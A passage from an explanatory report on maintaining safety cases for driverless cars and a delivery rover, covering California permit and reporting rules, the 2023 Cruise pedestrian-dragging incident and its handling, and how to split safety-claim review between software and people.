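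The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, thinks the reporting thresholds are too low. It objects that "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and that a car may need a tow after a minor crash damages a sensor. It also expects American companies to have to report the same events twice. The complaint about duplication is fair, but low thresholds are useful because minor injuries are more common than serious ones and can reveal a problem earlier. A regulator can easily set aside a report about a bandage.

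Consumer Reports wants each report to include whether the car had left its operating domain, whether a system had failed, and whether a remote operator was involved. It also wants companies to report how far their cars drive, because a count of crashes means little without the mileage.

Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies with a deployment permit must already report every quarter on miles driven, system failures and driverless cars that got stuck. They also send the DMV the crash reports they send to NHTSA. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority.

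The company still has to work out which claims in its safety case are contradicted by the events in these reports. If a car ignores a police officer's hand signal, that might contradict a claim about detecting people, a claim about interpreting gestures, or both.

### Changes that need a new permit review

In California, a company must apply to amend its permit before it makes any of seven changes:

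| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Level of automation | A car that needed a person ready to take over no longer does |
| Type of road | City streets to freeways |
| Maximum speed, by more than 15 mph | 35 mph to 55 mph |
| Geographic area | A second city |
| Removal of a restricted condition | Driving in fog |
| Make or model of vehicle | The same software in a new van |
| Days or hours of operation | Night service |

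The application must describe an updated safety case, supported by data from road tests or simulation. The company must also drive at least 25,000 more test miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks and 10,000 for low-speed vehicles. The law firm Covington advises manufacturers to allow time for this when they plan changes.

The list of changes that require an amendment is clear, but it does not match the risks very closely. A company needs an amendment to extend its service by an hour, but not to raise its maximum speed from 30 to 45 mph, which more than doubles the braking distance. Software updates are not on the list. The California DMV can immediately suspend a permit if a company deploys autonomous functions that its application did not disclose, but a retrained network that does the same job less well has no new function.

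If the DMV reviewed every update, it would have to examine dozens a year, and the reviews could delay the fix for a dangerous fault. As a reasonable compromise, companies could send the DMV a short notice with each major release, naming the claims they had reopened and the evidence they had renewed.

The permits also have no expiry date. A company that makes none of the seven changes may never have to submit an updated safety case unless the DMV asks for one. British nuclear sites must review their safety cases periodically under their licences, even if nobody has changed anything.

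### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It hit the woman and stopped, but its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

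A safety case that relied on pulling over after a crash needed evidence that the car could tell whether anyone was under it or caught on it. The other driver mostly caused the first collision, and Cruise could reasonably have argued that its car had little time to avoid it. The dragging resulted from the car's faulty response after the collision.

Cruise's staff then handled the incident badly. By the next morning, many of them knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff who met officials that day meant to rely on the video to show what had happened. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and the staff did not mention the dragging. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise's statements to journalists also left out the dragging.

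A single clear breach of a claim about what the cars do after a collision should have been enough for Cruise to reopen that claim and restrict the fleet until engineers understood the cause. But Cruise kept its other driverless cars running in California with the same software until the state's DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operation everywhere, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

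In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over crash reports that left out the dragging. It also admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

California's current rules would help with some of this, because the DMV can demand video and other details of an incident and can set a short deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. But the mandatory recorder only has to keep sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and the dragging happened afterwards. A rule designed to cover crashes like this one would also require the recorder to keep data from the collision until rescuers take charge.

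The rover's company can decide in advance who saves the recordings, who may stop the fleet, and who tells the Health and Safety Executive. It should require the first report to include the worst fact anyone in the company knows at the time. A yearly drill would show whether staff can do all this in the middle of the night.

### Automatic updates or human review

Safety cases are expensive to maintain by hand, and people make mistakes. Software can find every claim that cites an outdated test within seconds of a search, repeat a short proof overnight, and do both consistently across many updates. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest automating the upkeep of claims with little impact and having people handle high-stakes ones.

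That division is reasonable, but somebody has to decide which claims have little impact, and the answer can change. A building manager would probably have classed the glass partitions as office refurbishment, but because of them, the claim on which the rover's safety case most depends had to be checked again. Software can also repeat an old mistake indefinitely, for example by rechecking an incorrect formula after every update.

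It seems safest to let software reopen a claim, slow the rover down or close a route without human approval, but to have a person who did not make the change decide whether to close a claim again, loosen a threshold or restore full speed. Software can impose restrictions alone because a mistaken one usually only delays the rover. For a car on a fast road, though, the automatic restriction itself needs a safety argument.

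Even this rule can fail if there are too many alarms. With 200 monitored assumptions, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in a month, the reviewer would get an average of two false alarms a month, which is manageable. At 10% there would be 20, and the reviewer might start to approve them without reading the logs. The company should track how long each review takes and how often the reviewer refuses to close a claim. If every review takes two minutes and nobody has refused in a year, the reviewer is probably approving claims without checking them.
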